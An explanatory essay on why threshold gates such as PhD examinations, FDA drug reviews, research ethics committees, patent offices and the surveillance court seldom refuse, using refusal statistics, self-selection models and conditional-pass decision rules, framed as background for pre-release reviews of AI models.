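# Why gatekeeping evaluations seldom refuse, and what this predicts for reviews of AI models before release

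## What a gatekeeping evaluation is and how often different gates refuse

A gatekeeping evaluation is an assessment whose result decides whether something may go ahead. For example, examiners read a thesis before the university awards a doctorate, a regulator reviews trial results before a company may sell a new drug, and an ethics committee reads the plan of a medical study before researchers may enrol a patient. Below, "gate" means such an evaluation, "gatekeeper" means the person or body that makes the decision, and "candidate" means the person, product or plan being decided on. Unlike a restaurant reviewer, a gatekeeper can stop the candidate. Many gatekeepers seldom do. When they find faults, they more often let the candidate through on condition that the faults are fixed.

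Leading AI developers now assess their new frontier models for dangers before release, such as whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test some of the models too. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, and it can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on its own. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. The company may offer it through an app or a paid connection, which it can later switch off, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), which nobody can then recall. This pre-deployment review is a recent kind of gate, so its record is short. Universities, drug regulators and patent offices have been deciding on candidates for much longer, and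 their records can suggest what to expect.

### Outcomes and errors

Many countries require cars to have regular roadworthiness inspections. The inspector can pass the car, refuse it, or give it a conditional pass. If she refuses it, the owner may not drive it, but he may repair it and bring it back. With a conditional pass, the car may stay on the road provided that the owner fixes a fault, such as replacing a worn tyre by the end of the month. In general, a refusal is a decision that the candidate may not proceed, whether or not it may try again. A conditional pass is permission to proceed provided that someone fixes named faults, before or after the approval takes effect.

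Most institutions divide the outcomes more finely than this. The Health Research Authority oversees the committees that vet medical studies, and its *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England* defines four "opinions". A favourable opinion is a plain pass. A favourable opinion with conditions asks for small changes that the committee need not see again. An unfavourable opinion means that significant ethical issues remain unresolved. A provisional opinion means that the committee wants issues addressed or more information before it will decide. This postpones the decision, but it works as a conditional pass where nearly every study that receives one later gets a favourable opinion.

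British doctoral examiners have a similar range of outcomes, which Vitae, an organisation that supports researchers' careers, describes as running from an outright pass through minor and major corrections to a lower degree or an outright fail. In the early 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a separate name for the middle outcome, and answered an application with "approval", "approvable" or "not approvable", according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006), a consultancy's study of 77 applications. The study also found that, for a number of drugs that needed more than one review, faults from the FDA's first letter were still unresolved at the second. The agency approved these drugs anyway and turned the faults into commitments for the company to meet once the drug was on sale.

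A gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. A false pass is the approval of a candidate that should have been refused, such as a car whose brakes are about to fail. A false refusal is the refusal of a candidate that should have been approved, such as a sound car refused because the inspector's gauge is faulty. The refusal rate, the share of submitted candidates that the gatekeeper refuses, does not measure how often either error occurs. Suppose an inspector refuses 40 cars out of 1,000. If exactly those 40 were unsafe, she made no mistakes. If 200 were unsafe, including those 40, she let 160 unsafe cars back onto the road. Her refusal rate is 4% in both cases, so telling them apart requires another source of information about the cars' true condition.

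Such a source seldom exists, though English ethics committees provide a small one. An applicant who receives an unfavourable opinion can appeal, and a second committee then reviews the same application. The HRA counted seven appeals in the year to March 2024. The second committee approved four of the studies (three of them after a provisional opinion) and turned one down again, and the other two applicants were advised to resubmit their studies as new applications. This suggests that some refusals depend on which committee reviews the application. It does not prove that the first committee was wrong four times, since the second may have been more lenient, and researchers with a hopeless case presumably do not appeal.

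### Thresholds and limited places

Leading scientific journals and grant panels refuse most of what they receive because they have a limited number of places, so their refusal rates are a poor measure of how strict they are. A panel that can fund only 20 of 100 proposals must refuse 80, even if all 100 are excellent. If only 50 researchers apply for the same 20 grants the next year, the refusal rate drops from 80% to 60% without any change in standards. Each mistaken acceptance also causes a mistaken refusal, because a weak proposal that gets a grant takes it from a better one.

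A threshold gate, by contrast, can pass every candidate that is good enough. No quota limits the number of doctorates, safe drugs or roadworthy cars, so the refusal rate could in principle be anywhere from zero to 100%. The review of an AI model before release is also a threshold gate, since approving one model doesn't take a place from another. Some tests look like threshold gates but are really competitions, as when an examiner grades on a curve and fails the bottom fifth whatever their marks. The interesting comparisons are among true threshold gates, where the ratio of places to candidates can't explain a low refusal rate.

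### How often threshold gates refuse

DiscoverPhDs, a website for prospective students, compiled the figures for British doctorates in *PhD Failure Rate*, using records that 14 universities released in response to freedom of information requests. The figures cover candidates who sat the viva, the oral examination on the finished thesis. Among those who passed, about 5% had no corrections, 79% had minor amendments and 16% had major ones. Nearly all of those who failed received a lesser degree, the MPhil. Some universities gave only the overall result, so the split between minor and major amendments is less certain than the pass rate. The sample also leans towards large research universities such as Oxford, Edinburgh and Imperial College London.

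*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) is the most careful count for new drugs. It uses the FDA's own letters and reviews for 302 drugs with active ingredients new to the American market. The FDA approved half of them at first review. Companies resubmitted 87 of the 151 that failed, and the FDA eventually approved 71 of those, with a median delay of 435 days. First-review approval rates also varied considerably within the agency. The FDA approved 68% of the drugs it had given priority because they promised a significant improvement in treating a serious condition, and 40% of the rest.

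The law professor Dennis Crouch (2026) followed every published US patent application of the past two decades to its final outcome. He found that the share granted fell from about 71% for applications filed in 2001 to 59% for those filed in May 2006, then rose to 82% for those filed in early 2020. An earlier study, *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?* (Carley and Hegde), tracked 2.15 million applications filed between 1996 and 2005.

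The lowest refusal rate belongs to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must certify an interstate gas pipeline before a company may build it. The figure comes from a congressional hearing, House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Pipelines Over People* (2021), where the subcommittee's chairman, Jamie Raskin, called the agency a rubber stamp. Raskin put its approval rate above 99.9%, but six denials among 1,021 applications make it 99.4% at most, and less if companies withdrew any. (The Hill's *House probe* reported 1,021 approvals and six rejections, which hardly alters the result.)

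Some threshold gates refuse often, however. Law graduates normally have to pass a bar examination with a set pass mark before they can practise in an American state. In California, more than half of the examinees failed in July 2026, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026).

| Gate | Candidates | What counts as a refusal | Refusal rate | Source |
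|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gas pipeline certificates | 1,021 applications, 20 years to 2020 | FERC denied the application | 0.6% | House Committee on Oversight and Reform |
| British PhD examinations | 26,076 candidates, 14 universities, 2006–2017 | Candidate sat the viva and gained no doctorate | 4% | DiscoverPhDs |
| Research ethics committees, England | 608 drug trials with a provisional opinion, April 2023–March 2024 | Committee then gave an unfavourable opinion | 4% | HRA |
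| US patents, recent | Published applications filed in early 2020 and since resolved | Applicant abandoned the application | 18% | Crouch |
| US patents, older | 2.15 million applications filed 1996–2005 | No patent without a follow-on application | 44% | Carley and Hegde |
| New drugs, US, eventual result | 302 drugs first submitted 2000–2012 | No FDA approval by June 2013 | 26.5% | Sacks and colleagues |
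| New drugs, US, first review | The same 302 drugs | No FDA approval at first review | 50% | Sacks and colleagues |
| California bar examination | 7,942 examinees, July 2026 | Examinee failed | 52% | NCBE |

### Why the rates are not directly comparable

The FDA's rate in the refusal column is about twelve times that of a British university, but this overstates how much stricter the FDA is, because much of the difference lies in what each institution counts as a refusal. If the FDA turns down an application and the company has to run another trial, the drug counts as a failure at first review. If British examiners ask for major corrections to a thesis, which may include new research according to Vitae, a candidate who completes them counts as a pass. Counting the major corrections in DiscoverPhDs' figures as refusals would raise the rate at the first examination from 4% to about 19%. Patents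 are the extreme case, because a rejection usually opens a negotiation. Patent Trademark Blog's *What is the utility patent probability of success?*, a law firm's digest of the study of 1996–2005 filings, reports that examiners rejected 86.4% of applications at least once and allowed only 11.4% without any rejection.

The refusal rate also depends on whether it includes attempts that applicants formally end themselves. The US patent office can reject an application repeatedly, but in Crouch's data every application that does not become a patent ends as abandoned, so the 18% in the table is the share that applicants gave up on. Canada's drug regulator, Health Canada, considered 272 new active substances between December 2015 and the end of 2022 and approved 257, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*. That leaves 15 without approval, or 5.5%, but Health Canada formally refused only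 two. Companies withdrew the others, in 11 cases after Health Canada had pointed out gaps in the data that would have ruled out approval. Counting only formal refusals would put the rate below 1%. Sacks and colleagues left withdrawn applications out of their American count, though there were only seven.

Some published first-review approval rates leave out the drugs that were refused. RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* (2026), from a society of regulatory professionals, quotes an FDA official as saying that 85% of the year's new drugs were approved at first review. That is a share of the drugs the FDA approved, so it excludes any that the agency turned down in 2025. Counted the same way, the rate for 2000–2012 is 151 out of 222, or 68%, rather than the 50% found by counting all applications. First-review approval may well have become more common, but by much less than the jump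 from 50% to 85% suggests. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026* (2026), a software vendor's compilation, compares 87% for 2013–2023 with the earlier 50% and calls the change a substantial improvement, but the comparison holds only if both studies divided by all applications. The compilation also cites 54.1% for new drug applications from 2008 to 2017, a period that overlaps with the supposedly improved one.

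The approval rate for patents also depends on how applications are counted. An American inventor who meets resistance can file a continuation, a related follow-on application, and may win the patent there. Carley and Hegde leave such patents out of their success rate. Crouch counts each application separately, and Crouch (2026) warns in *The Third Way* that a single inventive effort may therefore appear several times. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds That Getting a Patent is Becoming More Difficult*, the press release for Carley and Hegde's study, reports a 40% approval rate for applications filed in 2005, whereas Crouch's series never falls below 59% in any month.

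Bar examinations have a version of the same problem, because people who fail can retake them, and one candidate can add several refusals before a single pass. Repeaters at California's February 2026 sitting had made 4.2 attempts on average, according to State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2026 Bar Exam Results* (2026). In July, 65% of California's first-time examinees passed, compared with 14% of its repeaters. Repeaters can therefore distort comparisons between states. Alabama and Arizona used the same test that month, and Alabama failed 48% of its examinees with a passing score of 260, while Arizona failed only 36% with a higher passing score of 270. First-time examinees did about equally well in both states, with 77% passing in Alabama and 74% in Arizona, but the pass rates that NCBE lists imply that repeaters made up roughly two fifths of the examinees in Alabama and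 only about a sixth in Arizona.

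## Why few refusals need not mean a lenient gate

A gate that refuses almost nobody may still be strict. If supervisors know that examiners fail weak theses, they will hold weak students back until the work is better, and the examiners will see few theses that deserve to fail. In this kind of self-selection, weak candidates stay away or are improved before they reach the gate. It is the best explanation for low refusal rates that doesn't assume the gate is lenient.

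### Two gates with the same refusal rate

Suppose two towns each have 1,000 cars due for inspection, and 200 cars in each town have bad brakes. The strict town's inspector catches 80% of the bad cars that come in, and the lenient town's inspector catches 10%. Neither refuses a sound car. A pass is worth £500 to an owner, the inspection costs £150 and new brakes cost £300.

An owner who replaces bad brakes first is sure to pass and gains £50. In the lenient town, he does better by not replacing them, since a 90% chance of £500, less the £150 fee, is worth £300 on average. In the strict town, the same gamble loses him £50 on average, so he replaces the brakes. Suppose 175 of the 200 owners in each town know about their brakes and the other 25 don't.

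| | Strict town | Lenient town |
|---|---|---|
| Cars inspected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad cars among them | 25 | 200 |
| Cars refused | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Bad cars passed | 5 | 180 |
| Bad cars as a share of all passes | 0.5% | 18% |

The refusal rates are identical, but the lenient inspector lets 36 times as many bad cars onto the road. If the 175 owners in the strict town had scrapped their cars instead of repairing them, the strict inspector would have refused 20 of 825, or 2.4%, and would have looked only slightly stricter than the lenient one.

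The example assumes that owners fix whatever is wrong, but candidates have most reason to improve what the gatekeeper can see. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models a government agency whose overseer can veto its new regulations but can observe only some of the work behind them. In the model, the threat of a veto can raise the quality of the regulations, but it also leads the agency to put too much effort into the work the overseer sees and too little into the rest. By the same logic, if an inspector tests only brakes, owners will keep their brakes in good order but may let their steering get worse.

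### Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models how firms decide what to submit, and tests the model on drug approvals by the FDA. The agenda is the set of products the regulator has to decide on, and it is "endogenous" because it depends on what firms expect the regulator to do. Many products can drop out before submission. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached clinical development, companies submitted only 2,789, or 16.7%, to the FDA. Fear of refusal can't explain all the others, since companies also drop drugs that don't work or won't sell.

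In the model, a firm has one product of quality *x*, a number between 0 and 1. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows *x*. The firm knows whether its product is a strong or a weak prospect, but the regulator knows only how common strong prospects are. The firm moves first, and can run up to two experiments before it submits the product or withdraws it. Each experiment succeeds or fails, and both sides see the result. Once the firm submits, the regulator approves or refuses. An approved product is worth *x* to the firm, before its costs, and *x* − *k* to the regulator, so she wants to approve only products whose expected quality is above her standard, *k*.

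Carpenter and Ting give formulas rather than a worked case, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a strong product starts out as if it had succeeded in 3 trials out of 10, a weak one as if it had succeeded in 2 out of 10, and *k* is 0.32. After one successful experiment, the strong product's expected quality is 4/11, or 0.36, which is above *k*. The weak product's is 3/11, or 0.27, and it needs a second success to get above *k*, at 4/12, or 0.33. This is a problem for the regulator because both firms can show her the same single success.

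If the gatekeeper approved every product with one success, every weak firm that had one would submit immediately. Because only a quarter of products are strong, the average submission would then fall below her standard. If she refused them all, she would lose the strong ones too. One equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour) is for her to refuse at random, just often enough that a weak firm gains nothing by submitting now instead of running a second experiment. When submission is expensive, a small risk of refusal is enough to remove that gain.

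With a submission cost of 0.24 and an experiment cost of 0.003, the formulas imply that firms submit about 214 of every 1,000 products and withdraw the rest. The regulator refuses about 5 of the 214, or 2.5%. Yet about 67 of the 209 products she approves, nearly a third, are weak ones with a single success. The same numbers permit a second equilibrium, in which no firm submits after only one experiment. The regulator then receives about 173 products and refuses about 2, or 1.3%. Although she refuses a smaller share, she approves far fewer products that fall below the standard, only about 9 of 170.

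The model therefore supports only part of the innocent explanation. The regulator deters the worst products without having to refuse them, but she can't screen out those just below her standard. Costly submission can even lead her to let more bad products through, because she takes a firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality and approves more readily.

The regulator's errors also depend on the size of the firm that submits. Large firms can usually run trials more cheaply than small ones. If a large firm submits after little testing, the regulator has less reason to suspect that it stopped to save money, so she trusts it more and makes more false passes. After long testing the prediction reverses, and she trusts small firms more, because a small firm that has paid for many expensive trials appears confident in its product.

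Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions using later label changes and data from foreign markets as signs of a bad approval. Among large firms' drugs with long development times, bad approvals became rarer in both sets of data as firm size increased. The evidence on drugs with short development times was weaker, and the only statistically significant result came from 18 drugs. The tests show which firms' drugs were more likely to be bad approvals, but not how many drugs the FDA should have refused.

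### Changes before filing at the surveillance court

Gatekeepers sometimes tell candidates what they will refuse before the candidates formally apply. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the government may carry out surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence, does this. It approves more than 99% of the applications counted in the Attorney General's yearly statistics, and critics have called it a rubber stamp.

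Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, replied in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that these statistics count only final applications. The government normally has to send the court a proposed application at least seven days earlier. A court lawyer examines it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add information, change the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. Walton cautioned that deciding whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgment call.

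The Department of Justice (2026) reported the figures for 2025 in both ways. The court approved all 250 final applications that requested electronic surveillance, modifying eight of them. It received 257 proposed applications, including those for physical searches alone, and granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. This second count treats an application as denied if the government withdrew it after learning that the court would not grant it. The court therefore refused none of the final applications and 1.2% of the proposed ones, and it approved 97% and 61% unchanged, respectively. Congress has required the courts to publish the second count since 2015, in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

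People disagree about what the changes show. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the 24.4% figure was "practically useless" without knowing what the court had objected to, and he doubted that its objections were very forceful. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, noted that the court's staff may meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could suggest that they work very closely together. Walton pointed out that judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps even more often, and had turned down only five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012. But the ordinary courts also look at proposed applications before the final ones, so their record is just as hard to interpret.

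Vladeck's objection seems right. The changes refute the idea that the court signs whatever it receives. However, Walton's figure includes changes to the information in an application, and the court may authorise the same surveillance on the basis of a better-argued application. Neither count shows how many of the approved applications the court should have refused.

### How to tell a strict gate from a lenient one

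The most direct way to tell the two towns apart is for an investigator to submit candidates with known faults without warning the gatekeeper. Self-selection can't affect the result, because the investigator doesn't mind being refused. If she sent 20 cars with bad brakes to each town, she could expect about 16 refusals in the strict town and two in the lenient one. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or the test measures only whether the gatekeeper can spot obvious fakes.

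When a gate has several assessors, some stricter than others, assigning candidates to them at random can help show whether the lenient ones pass too many. Suppose two assessors each receive 1,000 candidates at random. The strict one refuses 100 and the lenient one refuses 20, all of whom the strict one would also have refused. If 10 of the strict assessor's passes later fail, compared with 70 of the lenient assessor's, then about 60 of the 80 extra passes failed and should have been refused. If the two assessors' passes fail about equally often, most of those 80 were good candidates. This method works only if candidates can't choose their assessor, and it can't show whether the strict assessor is strict enough.

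Outsiders can also follow up the candidates that barely passed. They are more informative than passes in general, because even a lenient gate passes mostly good candidates when most candidates are good, as in the lenient town. If these marginal passes do badly, the pass mark is too low. Existing records are usually cruder. Carpenter and Ting used a government count of serious label changes after approval for 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985. Half of the drugs had such changes. A new warning doesn't prove that the FDA should have refused a drug, since the drug may still do more good than harm.

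Finally, an independent judge can assess the same candidates, and Carpenter and Ting used foreign regulators as that judge. Of 1,071 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1984, 6.1% later left the market in at least one other highly developed country, and 2.9% never entered five or more such markets. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that companies may have had commercial reasons for staying out. A foreign regulator who knows of the FDA's decision is also only partly independent. The comparison is even less useful for finding false refusals, because a good drug that every regulator turned down leaves no record of its success.

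### The 2009 test of private ethics boards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sent the same fictitious study to three private ethics boards, known in the US as institutional review boards (IRBs), and compared their decisions. Its head of special investigations reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009). Most IRBs used to belong to universities and hospitals, but companies increasingly rely on commercial ones, according to *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a briefing from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures.

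The investigators had no medical expertise. They invented a device company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a product to help women heal after surgery. The product matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators kept parts of the study plan vague and mentioned animal tests that never took place. They then searched online for independent boards and picked three that seemed to require less paperwork than others.

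One board conditionally approved the study, asking only for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators rewrote the form with material from the internet, and the board then approved the study unanimously. Its members recorded in their minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, but nobody checked the FDA's public database, which would have shown no such clearance.

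The other two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators withdrew the study from both before any further review. One wanted the results of the animal tests, and its manager later said she had worried about infection and possibly sepsis. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. One of its members called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it. Because of the withdrawals, a count of final decisions might not include either case as a refusal. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

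The approving board was Coast IRB, a Colorado company. *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript of the hearing on the test, includes a dispute about Coast's earlier record. Representative Edward Markey said that, according to Coast's own documents, it had approved all 356 studies it reviewed in five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, answered that the company had approved more studies than that and that Markey might be looking at audit figures. He promised a complete list and added that some audits had overturned earlier approvals.

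If Markey's figures are right, they fit either a strict board that received only good studies or a lenient board that approved everything. The approval of the planted study is substantial evidence for the lenient board, though a strict board could also miss one bad study by chance. A board that catches 80% of bad studies would miss one like this 20% of the time, and a board that catches 10% would miss it 90% of the time, so the approval multiplies the odds of a lenient board over a strict one by 4.5.

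How the board reached its decision is stronger evidence. According to Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, the doctor who led the review asked whether the FDA had really approved the product, then told colleagues that a lack of approval would not change his recommendation. The board's chair relied on that recommendation and voted for the study without reading all of it. The plan called for pouring a litre of the product into a patient's abdomen, but did not identify 97.5% of the product's contents. The forged licence was dated 1990, in a state where doctors must renew theirs every two years.

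Dueber replied that Coast had followed the regulations, which did not require it to check licences, and that it had never seen such a fraud before. Joanne Less, an FDA official, said that the board's approval would not have been enough to start the trial, because a device this risky also needed the FDA's permission. But that safeguard relies on the company to apply, and this company had lied about its FDA clearance.

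The test can't show how common such boards are, because the GAO tried only three, of which one approved, and chose them for their light paperwork. The GAO also didn't report how often the other two boards normally refuse, so readers can't check whether their earlier refusal rates would have predicted their better performance.

In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt enrolment in existing ones, after the FDA found several violations in Coast's handling of the fake study. Coast then closed (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*).

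## How the option of passing with fixes replaces refusal

When Coast IRB conditionally passed the fake study, it required only a simpler consent form, which did nothing to make the unidentified fluid safer. A gatekeeper who can ask for fixes will refuse fewer candidates than one who can only approve or refuse. Asking for fixes instead of refusing is often the right decision, but it is a mistake when the gatekeeper expects too much of the fixes.

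### When refusal is the cheapest choice

Let *p* be the probability, in the gatekeeper's judgment, that a candidate is bad. Let *F* be the harm from a false pass and *R* the harm from a false refusal. The expected harm is *pF* if she passes the candidate and (1 − *p*)*R* if she refuses, so refusing does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *F*). If a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false refusal, she should refuse any candidate with more than a 10% chance of being bad.

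Suppose she can also give a conditional pass. This adds *k* in extra work, whether or not the candidate was bad, and leaves a share *r* of the harm that a bad candidate would have done. Some harm may remain because nobody makes the fixes, the fixes don't work, or she missed a fault. The expected cost of a conditional pass is *k* + *rpF*, so refusal has a lower expected cost only when *p* is greater than (*R* − *k*)/(*R* + *rF*).

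If *k* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.2, refusal starts at a *p* of about 0.34 instead of 0.10. A conditional pass is also better than a plain pass once *p* exceeds *k*/((1 − *r*)*F*), or about 0.007 here. The option therefore makes her more lenient towards doubtful candidates but stricter with fairly good ones, whom she would otherwise have passed without asking for changes.

The right threshold for refusal depends heavily on *r*. If the fixes actually leave 80% of the harm, a gatekeeper should refuse once *p* reaches about 0.12. If she believes that *r* is 0.2, she will wrongly give a conditional pass to every candidate with a *p* between 0.12 and 0.34. For a candidate with a *p* of 0.25, she calculates an expected loss of 0.50 from a conditional pass and 0.75 from a refusal, but the true expected loss from the conditional pass is 1.85.

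The table applies the rule to 100 imaginary candidates.

| Chance that the candidate is bad | Candidates | Best choice without conditional passes | Her choice if she believes *r* is 0.2 | Best choice if *r* is really 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5% | 20 | Pass | Conditional pass | Conditional pass |
| 20% | 7 | Refuse | Conditional pass | Refuse |
| 50% | 3 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

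She refuses 10 of the 100 without conditional passes and three with them. If she is right about the fixes, the option reduces the total expected loss from about 19 to 10. If *r* is really 0.8, the loss rises to about 23, and she would have done better without the option. Outsiders would see a refusal rate of 3% in both cases.

If fixes removed all the harm, it would be worth refusing only candidates who were at least 95% likely to be bad. Fixes that left more than about 94% of the harm, such as Coast's consent form, would never be worth asking for.

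### Grades of passing in the PhD examination

British doctoral examiners have many ways to avoid a refusal. The University of Sheffield's *Examination outcomes and reports* lists eight recommendations that examiners there can make after a first viva. A candidate with minor corrections gets three months to make them, and one with major corrections gets six. Neither candidate can fail the degree, although the university may withdraw one who doesn't finish the corrections in time. One examiner, usually the one from the candidate's own university, checks the corrections. If they are unsatisfactory, the examiners may ask for more work and the university may extend the deadline. A less favourable outcome is resubmission, which gives the candidate a year to revise the thesis before both examiners assess it again.

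Sheffield's examiners can choose major corrections for a thesis that "will merit" the degree but does not yet meet the requirements. To do so, they must predict what the candidate will do, which amounts to estimating *r*. Under the University of Leeds' *Understand viva outcomes*, examiners make a similar prediction before referring a thesis for resubmission. They need evidence that it could succeed and must believe that the candidate can complete the work.

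Leeds also requires more steps for some refusals than for passes. Examiners can't give a PhD candidate the lower MPhil degree at the first attempt without holding a second viva. After a resubmission, they can pass the revised thesis without a second viva but must hold one before recommending a lower award or a fail. The published guidance doesn't require a second viva for an outright fail at the first attempt, but that result is final.

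A second viva protects candidates against a hasty refusal, but it also makes every refusal more work, including correct ones. If it added 0.3 to the loss from refusing in the example above, the threshold would rise from 0.34 to 0.45. Examiners would then pass some candidates with fixes simply because refusing them was more work.

The milder categories can also cover more serious faults. At Leeds, "minor amendments" can include small amounts of new data collection or experimentation. For theses submitted from September 2026, the university has extended the time for these amendments from 12 weeks to six months, the same time Sheffield allows for major corrections. *A study of the PhD examination* (Houston, 2018) found similar flexibility in interviews with examiners. One recalled a student whose re-analysis counted as a minor correction because it left the findings unchanged. This examiner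 thought major corrections were rare because so much could count as minor.

Houston observed ten vivas at six British universities and carried out 43 interviews. Only four of the 14 examiners who gave figures on failure had ever failed a candidate. Mullins and Kiley (2002), in *It's a PhD, not a Nobel Prize*, found similar reluctance in Australia, where most universities held no viva. The 30 experienced examiners they interviewed had assessed more than 300 theses between them over 10 to 15 years and recalled ten failures, or about 3%. These examiners may have seen better theses than most, since they were prominent in their fields and supervisors were unlikely to send them weak work.

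Self-selection explains some of the low failure rate. One of Houston's interviewees estimated that only eight or nine of every 15 students in the field reached the final examination. Others said universities' assessments during the degree had become more rigorous and now stopped weak students early.

But other interviewees described conditional passes given in place of refusals. A supervisor told Houston that weak students "who perhaps should fail" usually got a referral with detailed feedback instead, and that students who followed the feedback and still failed would have grounds for appeal. The examiners' list of fixes then replaces the general standard, so a candidate who completes the list can expect to pass even if the thesis is still poor. The supervisor may have overestimated this risk, because Sheffield, for one, doesn't allow appeals against academic judgment, but an examiner who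 believes an appeal would succeed will still act on that belief.

Examiners also favour fixes because of how they see their task. Mullins and Kiley distinguish between summative assessment, which decides whether a candidate passes, and formative assessment, which gives feedback to help the candidate improve. Students saw the thesis examination as summative, but most of the experienced examiners treated it as formative. One described its purpose as bringing the work or the student "up to speed". An examiner with that purpose will tend to list improvements, even without any discomfort at failing someone.

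Some examiners also ask for different fixes depending on what the candidate plans to do next. Two science examiners told Houston that they might demand less from someone leaving academia. One saw little point in making such a person improve a statistical method they would never use again. This fits the decision rule, because a weakness that never affects later research does less harm. However, the candidate receives the same degree as everyone else, and a future employer can't see which fixes the examiners didn't require.

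Houston argues that corrections and referral relieve the pressure to pass weak candidates while maintaining standards. This is right if examiners would otherwise have passed the same theses unchanged, but if they would have refused them, the option lowers the standard unless the fixes work. We can't tell from the interviews how often each happens, because every examiner had the option. Most interviewees thought their own decisions had been correct. One supervisor thought more candidates should probably fail or receive a lower degree, and a self-described tough examiner thought results were slightly too generous, but for far fewer than 30% of candidates.

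The examination isn't a formality, though. In *Dr Gillian Houston on doctoral examination*, an interview about her research, Houston says the viva changed the outcome in three of her ten cases, twice for the better and once for the worse.

### Do people simply prefer the middle option?

Examiners might choose corrections partly because that option lies between an outright pass and a refusal. In *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992), people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the researchers added an expensive camera, 57% chose the mid-priced one and 22% the cheap one. Psychologists call this the compromise effect. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) found a similar pattern among people playing jurors, who were more likely to choose a given verdict when it stood between a milder and a harsher one.

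These experiments added an extreme option and made the option next to it more popular. A conditional pass instead adds an option in the middle. The decision rule predicts that it will take candidates from both passing and refusal, so its popularity isn't evidence of bias. A better test would give some examiners a harsher outcome, such as a permanent ban on resubmitting, and check whether they refused more often than the others. If they did, with the same theses and the same stakes, refusal's position among the options would be influencing them.

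The effect is probably weak in expert panels. Shoppers may choose the middle camera because they don't know how much quality they need, whereas experienced examiners know what each outcome involves and have seen many theses. A simple preference for the middle option also explains British doctoral results poorly, since most candidates get minor corrections, which are near the top of the list of outcomes, rather than major corrections or resubmission.

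Corrections also offer a compromise when one examiner wants to pass a thesis and the other wants to fail it, because both get something. At Sheffield, examiners who can't agree normally have to wait for the university to appoint a third. They can avoid this by agreeing on a long list of corrections, even if neither of them thought that was the best outcome at first.

### Refusals that let the candidate return

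A gatekeeper can also refuse a candidate now and let it come back later, as the FDA does with new drugs. In the study by Sacks and colleagues, the agency later approved 71 of the 151 drugs it had turned down at first review: 55 at the second review, 13 at the third and three after that. For these drugs, the first refusal worked much like a conditional pass, except that the drug stayed off the market until the company had dealt with the FDA's objections.

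Among the drugs the FDA initially refused, 76% of those it never approved during the study had problems with evidence of effectiveness, compared with 39% of those it approved later. Safety problems were about equally common in the two groups. This suggests that companies could often resolve a safety concern, for instance by supplying a missing study, but had more trouble winning approval for a drug that didn't work well enough. In 11 cases, more patients had died on the new drug than on the treatment it was compared with, and the FDA approved none of those drugs by the end of the study.

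The right to return makes a mistaken refusal less harmful, because a good candidate loses time rather than its only chance. If this reduced *R* from 1 to 0.3 in the earlier example, refusal would start at a *p* of about 0.12 instead of 0.34, even with good fixes available. This may help explain why the FDA refuses half of new drugs at first review while British examiners refuse so few theses. The delay still matters. The longest for a drug was 2,374 days, about six and a half years, during which patients who might have benefited went without it.

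The FDA can keep refusing the same application for a long time. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* examined 260 applications for HIV drugs intended for poorer countries. The agency sent at least one letter listing deficiencies to 95 of the applicants, a second to 42 and a third to 20. One application received six. Nearly nine tenths of the reasons for these letters concerned manufacturing, labelling or factory inspections. A company can fix such faults, and an inspector can check whether it has. Trying again without fixing them is less likely to succeed at the FDA, though Booz Allen Hamilton found that the agency did approve some drugs whose original faults remained.

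### Wearing down the patent examiner

American patent applicants can return indefinitely after a rejection. Patent Trademark Blog reports that examiners rejected 86.4% of the applications filed between 1996 and 2005 at least once. The overall success rate that Carley and Hegde found implies that about half of these rejected applications still became patents without a follow-on application, which is close to the 47% of refused drugs that the FDA later approved.

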